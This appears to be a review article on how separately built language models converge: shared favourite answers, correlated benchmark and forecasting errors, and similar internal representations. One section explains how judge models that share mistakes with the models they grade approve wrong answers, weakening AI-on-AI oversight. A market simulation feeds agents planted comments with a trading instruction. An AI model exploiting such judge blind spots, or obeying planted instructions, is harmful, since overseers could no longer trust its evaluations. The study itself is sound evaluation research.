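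Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 4 Scout avoid the most common answer equally often, but Llama mostly repeats the same unusual answers while Mixtral varies them. Llama's unusual answers are therefore more persistent, and the score alone does not capture this difference.

Small differences in rank mean little. The 90% interval for GPT-6 Astra's score, from a bootstrap over categories, runs from 1.24 to 1.60 and contains the scores of 46 other models. Newer models also don't always give more common answers. Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower than Claude Fable 5 (1.30 against 1.76), but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores higher than Claude Sonnet 5 (1.98 against 1.19).

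### Word frequency, temperature and format

Word frequency alone does not explain why models agree. The most common answer makes up 63% of the pool, but it would make up about 12% if models chose members of a category in proportion to how often the words appear in ordinary text. Among the 176 fruits in the July data, "apple" appeared 133 times, "mango" 35, "banana" 7 and "orange" once, although "orange" is a common word. Parikh suggests that models favour examples with no second meaning, and "orange" is also a colour.

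Training text could still be the source despite this null result, because passages in which someone gives an example of a tree may mention oaks far more often than ordinary text does. A later section describes a separate experiment on when such favourites appear during training.

Differences in temperature could also affect the scores, because a model that samples more widely gives more rare answers. Parikh therefore repeated the prompts at temperature 0, but 47 of the 105 services ignored the setting. For those models, the second run shows only whether the first result repeats.

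Where services did comply, the test separated two kinds of unusual model. In the July data, WizardLM-2's originality fell from 2.93 bits to 1.05, so most of it came from random sampling. GPT-4 Turbo and the Llama models still gave unusual answers when limited to their top choice.

Most modal answers also stayed the same when models could reply freely instead of in one word. The one-word limit matters more for categories such as painters and composers, where it favours people known by a single name.

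In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) made a larger change to the format of the July prompts by asking for answers in JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of 31 categories, and its share usually grew, with "serendipity" rising from 41% to 64% of the free word choices. Asking for the answer in square brackets instead made answers slightly more varied.

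Individual models' habits were less stable than the pooled favourites. Parikh took 144 cases in which a model had repeatedly given the same unusual answer in chat, and ran each one 20 more times in both formats. JSON significantly changed the answers in 76 cases (53%). It also introduced new habits, such as Claude Fable 5 always naming cerulean as a colour, which it never did in these chat runs.

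Replacing a word in the prompt with a near-synonym can change the answers even more. When Parikh asked the 44 July models to name a gemstone, 26% of answers were "sapphire", 25% "diamond", 23% "ruby" and 16% "emerald". When the prompt asked for "a precious stone", 87% were "diamond". How much the models appear to agree about gems therefore depends on which wording is tested.

The choice of models has less influence. Related models could answer alike and so make one another's answers look common, and 15 of the 105 are versions of Claude. But scoring each model only against unrelated ones barely changes the ranking. In the July version, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.985.

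### How concentrated people's answers are

The census also has a human baseline. Psychologists have collected category norms since the 1950s by asking people to list members of a category, usually as many as they can in 30 or 60 seconds. One standard measure is first-rank frequency, the number of people who name a given member first (Banks and Connell, 2022, *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories*).

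Parikh compared the models' answers with the first answers given by US undergraduates in norms published in 2004. In 18 of 20 categories, the most common answer took a larger share among the models than among the students. In the July version, that share averaged 66% for models and 36% for students. For trees, "oak" made up 94% of the models' answers and 31% of the students'. The clearest exception was countries, where two thirds of the students named the United States, while the models' answers were mainly split between Canada, Japan and France.

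The students were starting a list, whereas the models had to give a single answer. The students are also a narrow sample, and norms change with time and place. Banks and Connell report that US norms from 1969 and 2004 correlated above 0.90 for colours but only 0.05 for types of dance. The four most common dances were the waltz, frug, twist and foxtrot in 1969, and ballet, tango, salsa and hip hop in 2004.

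Where people live matters most for categories such as birds. *Updated Australian category norms for neuropsychological and cognitive testing* (Zheng, Brady and colleagues, 2026) compared lists from 1,011 Australian adults with the British norms. The correlation was 0.92 for precious stones but 0.43 for birds. The 0.43 is based only on birds that appear on both lists, so it understates the difference. It excludes the blue tit, for example, which British participants named second most often but which is not on the Australian list.

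A human sample from many countries and age groups would probably give more varied answers than US students, which would widen the gap with the models. But the norms can't show whether people are as persistent as models, because each person gave only one first answer per category.

### Change over three months

Companies can update a model without changing its name, so a repeated measurement may differ because the model has changed. To detect this drift, researchers need a noise floor, the difference they would expect between two sets of runs from an unchanged model.

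A few weeks after the first measurements, Parikh retested three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family (Luna, Terra and Sol) with eight runs per prompt instead of four. Each model's most common answer changed in 3 to 5 of the 31 categories, which Parikh thinks may reflect tuning after release.

Chance could explain much of this. If a model divides its answers 60 to 40 between two words, the most common word in four runs will differ from the most common word in eight further runs about 44% of the time, with ties broken at random. Seven to eleven such categories would produce 3 to 5 changes even if the model had not changed. Terra's switch from mustard to ketchup as its favourite condiment is harder to explain by chance, because it had answered "mustard" in all four of the original runs.

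The retest changed overall scores by only 0.02 to 0.16 bits. Between the July and October versions, Terra's score rose from 1.86 to 1.99 and Luna's from 1.52 to 1.60, while Sol's fell from 2.02 to 1.94. These changes are smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of categories, which is about 0.2 to 0.3 bits either way. The changes between versions also can't be attributed to drift alone, because the October version used three times as many prompts and a different set of models for comparison.

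### Apparent kinship between pairs of models

Two unrelated models can look closely related when most models give the same answers. Claude Opus 4.5 gives the most common answer 79% of the time and Grok 4.7 does so 73% of the time, so they must agree at least 52% of the time, whether or not they are related.

Models that avoid the most common answer also look alike, because there is often a common second choice. In the July data, "mustard" made up 95% of the condiment answers other than "ketchup", and "mango" made up 81% of the fruit answers other than "apple". If two models independently choose condiments other than "ketchup" at this rate, both will say "mustard" about 90% of the time. Asking for something unusual also produces common answers. When the prompt was "Name an unusual fruit", 44% of answers were "durian" and 34% were "rambutan".

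Parikh tested all 5,460 pairs of models for shared answers beyond what chance would produce. With that many tests, the usual 5% threshold would flag about 273 pairs even if no two models were related. The census therefore controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged pairs that are false alarms, using the Benjamini–Hochberg method. This sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

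p_k ≤ 0.05 × k / 5,460

where k is its position in the list. It flags that pair and every pair before it. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null is true.) On average, no more than about 5% of the flagged pairs should then be false alarms, provided that the null is right.

The test has three levels, each with a null that explains more of the agreement.

| What the null allows for | Pairs flagged |
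|---|---|
| How often a model would share answers with a random partner, with rare answers counting more | 259 |
| Also how often each model avoids the modal answer | 515 |
| Also how rare each model's other answers tend to be | 0 |

Under the first null, a shared habit of avoiding the most common answer looks like a special relationship between two models. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro each avoid that answer 51% of the time. If they do so independently, both will avoid it in 26% of cases, compared with 9% for two models that each avoid it 30% of the time. They therefore have nearly three times as many chances to share a less common answer.

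Allowing for avoidance nearly doubled the number of flagged pairs, probably because the first null had hidden some matches by predicting too many shared unusual answers for models that rarely give any. The second null still does not account for how far each model moves from the most common answers. In the July data, whenever Claude Opus 4.8 avoided the most common answer, it chose the second or third most common one, whereas only 35% of Hermes 4's distinct alternatives were that common. Two models that always pick the second most common answer will match more often than a null based on the average model predicts. Once the null allows for this tendency as well, no pair is flagged.

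Some models may still be related despite this result. A pair is flagged only if its p-value is below 0.05/5,460, or about one in 109,000. The controls may also remove part of what the test is meant to detect. If one developer's training methods make all its models favour the runner-up, that shared tendency is a result of kinship.

### Why pooling families finds more

In the October version, which also pools the pairs within each family, related models still share more rare answers than expected. The July version had concluded that the two tendencies fully explained the resemblance between related models.

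Both results can be true because pooling pairs detects effects too weak to see in any one pair. Suppose two unrelated models share one rare answer on average, and two related models share two. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events, a pair would need to share nine to pass the strictest threshold, and only about one related pair in 4,000 would. But the 15 Claude models form 105 pairs, which together would share about 210 rare answers, compared with 105 expected by chance. That excess would be easy to detect, even after allowing for the overlap between pairs.

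*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) also points to family resemblance. Bruckner asked 165 models for random or favourite numbers, letters, colours and similar items in four languages, usually 30 times per prompt, and compared the full distributions of answers, not only the shared answers. The comparison used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the two distributions' average minus their average entropy. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If one model always says 42 and another says 42 half the time and 47 otherwise, the divergence is 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31. Scherrer and colleagues' measure of inconsistency on moral questions is the same calculation with six distributions.

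Two halves of one model's answers had a median divergence of 0.14, which is the noise floor. The median was 0.23 for the same model on two companies' servers and 0.46 for different models. Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour, which was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% expected by chance.

That success is consistent with the census finding no related pairs. The nearest neighbour only has to be closer than the other models, and Bruckner did not remove any shared tendency to follow or avoid popular answers. Such a tendency can help identify a family even if it produces no unusual matches between two particular models.

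Similar answers do not reliably show that models share an origin. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but that model's answers are closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model. Bruckner concludes that heavy post-training can erase the signs of a model's origin.

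## Shared wrong answers on tests and forecasts

A test question has a right answer, unlike a request to name a tree, so accurate models must often agree. Their shared mistakes are more informative than their shared right answers. Most multiple-choice questions have several wrong options, so two models that err for unrelated reasons should often choose different ones.

### When both models are wrong

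*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. The study used stored answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford University's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random choice |
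|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032, mostly with ten options | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042, with four options | 60% | 33.3% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between the two models.

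They then used a regression to find which pairs of models agree most on errors. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate of agreement, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, where many architectures are secret, sharing a developer added 2.2 points. Two models on HELM that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average had a rate of agreement 13.5 points higher than an average pair. On Hugging Face, the difference was 5 points.

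The standard errors for these effects are too small, because the regression treats the 60,726 Hugging Face pairs as independent although each model appears in 348 of them. The random-choice baseline is also too low if models choose some wrong options more often than others. If wrong answers to every four-option question split 75%, 15% and 10%, two models choosing independently would match in 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10², or about 60%, of the cases where both err, which is the rate on HELM. Models could favour the same wrong option because of something they have in common, or because the option is misleading enough that people would choose it too.

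### Adjusting for chance

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use right and wrong answers together and subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with k options, and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, then

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

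The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both choose the same wrong option. The score is the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess:

score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.81 + 0.01/3 = 81.3% of them. If they agree on 90%, their score is (0.900 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813) = 0.46. The score has the same form as Cohen's kappa and is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree.

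The full version, called CAPA, uses the probability that each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice, so the score depends on confidence. For example, two identical models answering two-option questions score 0 if they always give the right option a probability of 60%. They score 1 if they are always completely certain and are right on 60% of the questions.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The scores rose with accuracy on both tests, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and BIG-bench Hard. They also rose in the version of the score that ignores probabilities, so growing confidence can't be the whole explanation. The rise was steeper among instruction-tuned models than among base models, and Goel and colleagues suggest similar tuning data may be the reason.

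### Allowing for question difficulty

Both studies leave out the possibility that some questions are harder than others. In the example of two models that are each right 90% of the time, suppose that 80 of every 100 questions are so easy that both models always answer them correctly. On the other 20, each model has a separate 50% chance of being right, and otherwise picks the same tempting wrong option. The models will agree on all the easy questions and half of the hard ones, which makes 90% in total and gives a score of 0.46, even though knowing one model's answer to a given question doesn't help predict the other's.

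Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards with difficulty included. (Nikhil Garg is an author of both this paper and the one by Kim and colleagues.) They used item response theory, which psychologists developed to separate the ability of test-takers from the difficulty of questions. The probability that model j succeeds on item i is

P(success) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

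where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. With aᵢ = 1, a model of average ability (θ = 0) succeeds 84% of the time on an item with d = 1 and 16% of the time on one with d = −1. If a test contains equal numbers of these items, two average models will each be right half the time. They will both be right or both be wrong on 73% of items, although a null based on accuracy alone predicts 50%.

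Jo and colleagues treat each answer option as a separate item. A model succeeds on an item by choosing the option if it is right or avoiding it if it is wrong, so the fitted difficulties can also account for tempting wrong options. To measure any remaining correlation between two models, they subtract each model's predicted probability of success on each item from its actual result (1 or 0), then correlate the two models' differences across items.

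Treating all the items as equally difficult made the models look strongly correlated, as in the earlier studies. Letting difficulty vary between items greatly reduced the correlations on both leaderboards, and some of those on HELM went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

This does not prove that the models are independent, because the question difficulties are estimated from the same models' answers. With ten copies of one model, every question would look either trivially easy or impossible, since the copies would all get it right or all get it wrong. Difficulty would then explain every answer, and no correlation would remain. Something similar happened when Jo and colleagues analysed only the OpenAI models on HELM. The models looked unrelated, and the correlation between them appeared only when the analysis included other developers' models.

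A second experiment confirmed the effect with 57 small models trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The forests looked uncorrelated when analysed alone, but correlated when analysed with other kinds of models. The choice of questions matters in a similar way, because equally hard questions reveal little about how abilities differ.

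Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough null can reproduce any pattern of right and wrong answers while treating the models as independent given the question. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which kinds of agreement count as ordinary. Agreement due to question difficulty is a natural choice, but a null that allows for many separate kinds of ability can also account for the resemblance between related models that the study was meant to detect.

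A further analysis gave each model two abilities instead of one, to see what the simple null had missed. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that matched their developers and families better than their accuracy or their strengths by subject, so some shared structure remains. On HELM, the two abilities reduced to one that closely followed accuracy. The HELM models may be independent once difficulty is included, or they may all be too alike for the data to show that they are dependent. Difficulty ratings from human test-takers would help separate these explanations, because they would not depend on the models.

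### Whether better models err more alike

More accurate models share a larger proportion of their wrong answers, but this may not mean that they have become more alike. As models improve, they stop missing the easy questions, so their errors are increasingly on questions with a tempting wrong answer or a faulty answer key.

A few faulty answer keys can have a large effect on how often models appear to share wrong answers. Suppose that 2% of four-option questions have a wrong option marked as correct, and that models otherwise err independently and choose among the wrong options at random. Two models that know the true answer to 60% of the questions would give the same answer in 35% of the cases where both are marked wrong. For two models that know 95%, this would rise to 87%, because in most of those cases both models would have correctly answered a question with a faulty key.

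To check whether difficulty explained their trend, Goel and colleagues sorted the questions by how many models got them right. The average score hardly changed with difficulty, apart from a slight rise on the hardest questions, and they concluded that difficulty was not a significant factor. But because this average covers models of all accuracy levels, the check does not show whether better models still score higher than weaker ones on questions of equal difficulty.

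The trend may not hold on every test either. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), which tests models on common-sense questions with a hidden catch, the five pairs of models with the most similar failures all came from a group of weaker open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. But the study used Jaccard similarity, which can't exceed 0.2 if one model fails on 10 questions and the other on 50. A model that rarely fails will therefore score low when compared with models that fail often, even if they share all of its failures.

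The effects of shared architecture and developer are better supported than the effect of accuracy. All the models on a leaderboard answered the same questions, so question difficulty alone can't easily explain why related models share more wrong answers than unrelated models of similar accuracy.

Errors caused by difficulty still matter to anyone who combines answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates made by teams of agents that all run the same model. Across questions, the correlation between teammates' errors was typically 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the question set. Subtracting the average error on each question in each run brought the correlation almost to zero. The teammates' errors were therefore nearly independent given the question, but averaging their estimates could not remove the error they shared.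 Removing the 5.5% of questions with a suspect answer key changed the shared error by only about 5%, so faulty keys were not the main cause.

### Forecasts that share an outcome

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "Yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Spiro defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

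Each error subtracts the same outcome, however, and this alone creates a correlation. If two sets of forecasts have equal variance and are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, then

correlation of errors = outcome variance / (outcome variance + forecast variance)

When half the answers are "Yes", the outcome variance is 0.25. Random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12, or 0.083. Two random-number generators would therefore have an error correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75, almost as high as the models' 0.77.

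The models did better than random numbers, and skill lowers the correlation to expect between forecasters' errors. The models' average squared errors (Brier scores) were between 0.16 and 0.18. If two forecasters each scored 0.17, their probabilities matched how often events happen, and their forecasts were unrelated to each other, their errors would correlate at about 0.53 when half the events happened. The models' errors correlated more strongly than that, but competent forecasters should make related forecasts, because some events are plainly more likely than others.

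A better test would analyse the events that happened separately from those that didn't. Within each group the outcome is the same for every question, so the models' errors can correlate only if their forecasts do. The test should also allow for what was knowable at the time, for instance by including the Metaculus crowd's forecast from the same date. A fair human comparison would use individual people's forecasts on the same questions. Spiro instead compares the models with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, taken from a 2014 study.

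The same flaw affects a smaller experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They calculated each model's error as its rating minus a human's, so a human rating that was too harsh would make every model look too generous.

Scoring forecasts as simply right or wrong avoids the problem, since two coin-flippers would have an error correlation of 0. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) found an error correlation of 0.68 between agents running the same model and 0.40 between agents running different models. By the design-effect formula, ten agents would be equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters in the first case and 2.2 in the second. Comparing the sizes of the errors and ignoring their direction would also give two random-number generators a correlation of about 0.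 By this measure, ten models in *TimeSeek* (2026) had correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41 with the prices on a prediction market.

### Trading on the same information

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' trades in a simulated share market were similar in ways that the correct response didn't explain. The researchers gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, recent price movements, and analysts' views. For each model, they estimated how strongly its trades followed the gap, subtracted the part of the trades that the gap explained, and correlated what was left with the same measure for the other models.

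This correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models. In a regression, the pair's average capability and whether they shared a provider together explained 48% or 58% of the variation, depending on the measure of capability. Sharing a provider had no detectable effect. But the 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they provide much less evidence than 21 independent observations would.

Differences in random noise could also produce this result. Suppose two models respond identically to price movements and analysts' views. If half the variation in each model's remaining trades is noise, the two models' remaining trades will have a correlation of 0.5. If a tenth is noise, the correlation will be 0.9. Capable models may just follow the same sensible cues more steadily. Ross and colleagues averaged five runs per scenario, which reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

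They then simulated whole markets that mixed copies of one model with traders who bought and sold at random. The price followed the true value more closely as the model's share of the market grew. In another version, all the agents read eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When models made up the whole market, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone.

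Each of these markets contained only one model, so the simulations don't test whether using several different models would help. Every agent also received the same misleading comments, which included an instruction to trade on a lower value. The harm came from this shared prompt, so otherwise unrelated models could have caused the same harm if they had followed it.

### Models that judge other models

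Shared errors matter most when one model checks another, because a judge that makes the same mistake will mark the wrong answer as correct. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions, and a weaker model is right on 60% and misses every question the judge misses. If both give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the judge will approve all of the weaker model's correct answers (60% of the test) and some of its wrong ones (0.6 × 20% = 12% of the test). The weaker model will then appear to be 72% accurate.

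Under the same assumptions, a model that is right 90% of the time would be scored as right only 86% of the time, because the judge marks correct answers wrong when they differ from its own. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. The scores were too high for models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same developer, and too low for more accurate models.

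Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Across 39 models, the judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After controlling for the models' accuracy, the correlation between marks and similarity was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

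Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. A judge model can produce the same pattern without any such preference if it grades against its own answers, because it then marks shared mistakes as correct. This would happen whether the shared mistakes came from training data or from hard questions, so these judges are no safer to use if difficulty turns out to be the cause.

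Choosing a judge from another family seems an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with 15 open-weight models from five families, which judged whether fixed claims were true. False agreement occurs when two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, then

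false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With both error rates at 20% and a correlation of 0.36, false agreement is 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16 = 9.8%. The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces false agreement to 8.2%, while lowering both error rates to 15% and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%.

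In the experiment, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. These figures come from simple classifiers trained to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With another type of classifier, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them (8.9% against 8.4%). False agreement within individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a judge's accuracy and its record with the particular model it checks are better guides to false agreement than its family.

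Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They gave the models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. Corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false agreements in their written verdicts, depending on the dataset. It misses cases in which a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers don't contradict each other. Finding the rest requires some human-verified answers, which Kim and colleagues recommend using to calibrate every combination of judge and model.

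## Similar internal representations in separately trained models

Separately trained models that share favourite answers and mistakes may also process their inputs in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. A photograph and its caption both partially record the same world, so models that learn enough from either kind of data should come to represent that world similarly. One proposed cause is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose models have fewer ways to differ.

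Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that did best on a varied set of tasks also had the most similar internal representations. They then compared language models with image models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its internal arrangement of the captions matched the image models' arrangement of the pictures.

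A representation is the pattern of activity inside a model when it processes an input. At each layer, or stage of calculation, a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, and researchers often average these lists to get one per text. They can't compare two models' lists number by number. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B uses lists of 1,536 numbers and EleutherAI's Pythia-1.4B uses lists of 2,048, and the tenth number in one has no connection with the tenth in the other.

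### Comparing lists of different lengths

Separately trained models may have internal representations of different sizes, so researchers compare how the models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. In this invented example, Model A represents each sentence with two numbers and Model B uses three.

| Sentence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs sleep | 2, 1 | 2, 1, 5 |
| Dogs run | 2, −1 | −2, 1, 5 |
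| Cats sleep | −2, 1 | 2, −1, 5 |
| Cats run | −2, −1 | −2, −1, 5 |

Model A mainly separates dogs from cats, and Model B mainly separates sleeping from running. Model B's third number never changes, so it becomes 0 once the researcher subtracts each column's average.

Nearest-neighbour overlap finds the k inputs closest to each input in each model and measures the share that the models have in common. With k = 1, the closest sentence to "Dogs sleep" is "Dogs run" in Model A and "Cats sleep" in Model B. The other three sentences also have different nearest neighbours in the two models, so the overlap is 0.

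Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models using every pair of sentences. Within each model, it measures how similar two sentences are by multiplying the matching numbers in their representations and adding up the products. This gives one table of similarities per model. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, with each table read as one long list.

The row for "Dogs sleep" is 5, 3, −3, −5 in Model A and 5, −3, 3, −5 in Model B. The other rows contain the same numbers in a different order, so CKA is (25 − 9 − 9 + 25)/(25 + 9 + 9 + 25) = 0.47.

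A third method rotates or reflects one model's points, without stretching them, until they lie as close as possible to the other model's points. This is called Procrustes alignment. Here the best move is to swap Model A's two numbers. "Dogs sleep" then sits at (1, 2), and the closest point in Model B is its own "Dogs sleep" at (2, 1). All four sentences find their partners, so the retrieval accuracy is 100%. (Real studies fit the rotation on some inputs and test it on others.)

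The same two models therefore score 0, 0.47 or 1, depending on the method. Retrieval can succeed whenever both models represent the same distinctions, but an item's neighbours also depend on which distinction each model represents most strongly.

### What unrelated models would score

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimate what these scores would be by chance by shuffling the pairing of inputs between the two models. For the overlap between sets of k nearest neighbours among n inputs, the average shuffled score is k/(n − 1), because each of the n − 1 other inputs has that chance of being in a random set of k. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is about 1%.

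The CKA score expected by chance can be far above zero. If two models produced only random noise, with d numbers for each of n inputs, their expected CKA would be about d/(n + d), which is 0.5 when n and d are both 1,024. Real representations are less varied than noise, which lowers this baseline, but it still rises with d. Reporting only the best match among all pairs of layers also favours models with more layers, because more comparisons produce a higher maximum.

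Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of images and text on 204 pairs of models. They set a similarity score to zero if shuffled data would reach it about 5% of the time or more, and rescaled the rest. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours rather than on the whole layout of their representations.

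In a pool of 1,024 captions, a caption's ten nearest neighbours can be only loosely related to it, because the pool contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested larger pools. The overlap between nearest neighbours in DINOv2, an image model, and OpenLlama, a language model, fell from 13.5% with 1,024 items to 0.8% with 15 million. The lower figure is still far above chance, but pairs of language models and pairs of image models kept much more of their overlap. When the neighbourhood was always 1% of the pool, the overlap between image and language models stayed stable too. Image and language models thus share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

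Language models' internal representations may be less similar in fine detail than in overall structure. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, measured the distance between every pair of sentence representations in each of 16 models, then correlated the distances across models. On web text, the correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs, but about 0.10 when they counted only each sentence's closest neighbours.

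Some of that drop is unavoidable, because distances between neighbours are all short and a narrower range lowers a correlation even if the noise is the same. Cutting the spread of the true distances to a third would by itself reduce the correlation from 0.53 to 0.11. On descriptions of pictures from a single category, such as one kind of animal, Koepke and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between six language models. The two studies used different models and texts, so neither result describes language models in general.

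### Five models in one space

In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) compared five small base models from different organisations. Four use the usual transformer design. The fifth, Mamba, compresses earlier text into a fixed-size summary instead of accessing each earlier token directly. The main tests used 160 short texts, leaving out code and other languages. They rotated all five models' representations towards their common average, so that no single model served as the reference.

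They then took a text they had not used for the fitting, found its position in one model, and looked for the nearest of 32 texts in another. At the final layer, this was the same text 91% of the time, and 93% on a second set of texts, compared with 3% by chance. A text's nearest neighbour was the same in two models in only 32% of cases on the first set and 41% on the second. This is far above chance (0.6%) but, as in the invented example, well below the retrieval rate.

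In the middle layers, retrieval fell to between 26% and 40%. Linear maps, which can stretch the space as well as rotate it, reached 56% to 67% there, so the models' middle layers share information that a rotation does not capture. Each model's final layer prepares to predict the next token, and this shared task may partly explain why the models are so alike there.

The shared space worked poorly for mathematical notation. In groups of ten texts, where chance is 10%, retrieval accuracy was 90% for commands and lists but 30% for mathematical expressions. Prose full of numbers reached 81%, so the symbols were probably the problem. The low accuracy may come from the fitting rather than from differences in how the models represent mathematics. Code and non-English text also did badly at first, but adding examples of both to the fitting raised their retrieval accuracy from 45% to 84%.

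There was only marginal evidence that the same categories of text resemble each other in different models' representations. An early comparison gave a correlation of 0.91 between models, but this fell to 0.81 without code and non-English text, which every model places far from everything else. Shuffling the texts between categories still gave an average correlation of 0.63, because even random groups of texts differ in traits such as word length.

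### One dictionary of features for four models

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. One feature might be active whenever a text mentions dogs. Researchers usually train and label a separate dictionary for each model. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four base models from different developers, with a separate encoder and decoder to connect each model to it.

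The shared dictionary reproduced 80.3% of the variance in the models' activity, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. Features computed from one model reproduced an average of 74.9% of the variance in another's activity. The correlation between a feature's strength in one model and its strength in another was 1.8 times as high as for features matched between separate dictionaries.

Training penalised features that failed to reconstruct the other models' activity, so it favoured this agreement. The result shows that one set of features can describe all four models, but not that dictionaries trained on each model alone would contain the same features. The comparison with separate dictionaries also needs a baseline for how much dictionaries trained on the same model differ. Two such dictionaries can disagree on most features, so a poor match between dictionaries trained on different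 models does not prove that the models differ.

Ognev and colleagues also replaced part of each model's activity with the shared dictionary's reconstruction while the model was running. On a scale where 0 means replacing that activity with its average and 1 means leaving it alone, next-token prediction scored 0.957 with the shared dictionary and 0.963 with separate dictionaries. The shared features therefore keep most of the information the models use to predict text. Researchers can separately test whether a feature has the same effect in every model by turning it up in each one, which is called steering, and comparing how the outputs change.

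### Which texts models represent alike

Average similarity over many texts can hide large differences between individual texts. In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) rotated the representations from groups of language models into a common space and scored each six-word sentence by how similarly the models represented it. Everyday scenes, such as someone sitting in a chair, scored highest, while technical statements and fragments of web pages scored lowest.

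Sentence predictability was the best single predictor of agreement. After controlling for word frequency and other properties, its correlation with agreement was 0.19, which accounts for about 4% of the remaining variation. The correlation for word frequency was about 0.04. Predictable kinds of sentence are the most common in training, so similar training text could explain the effect.

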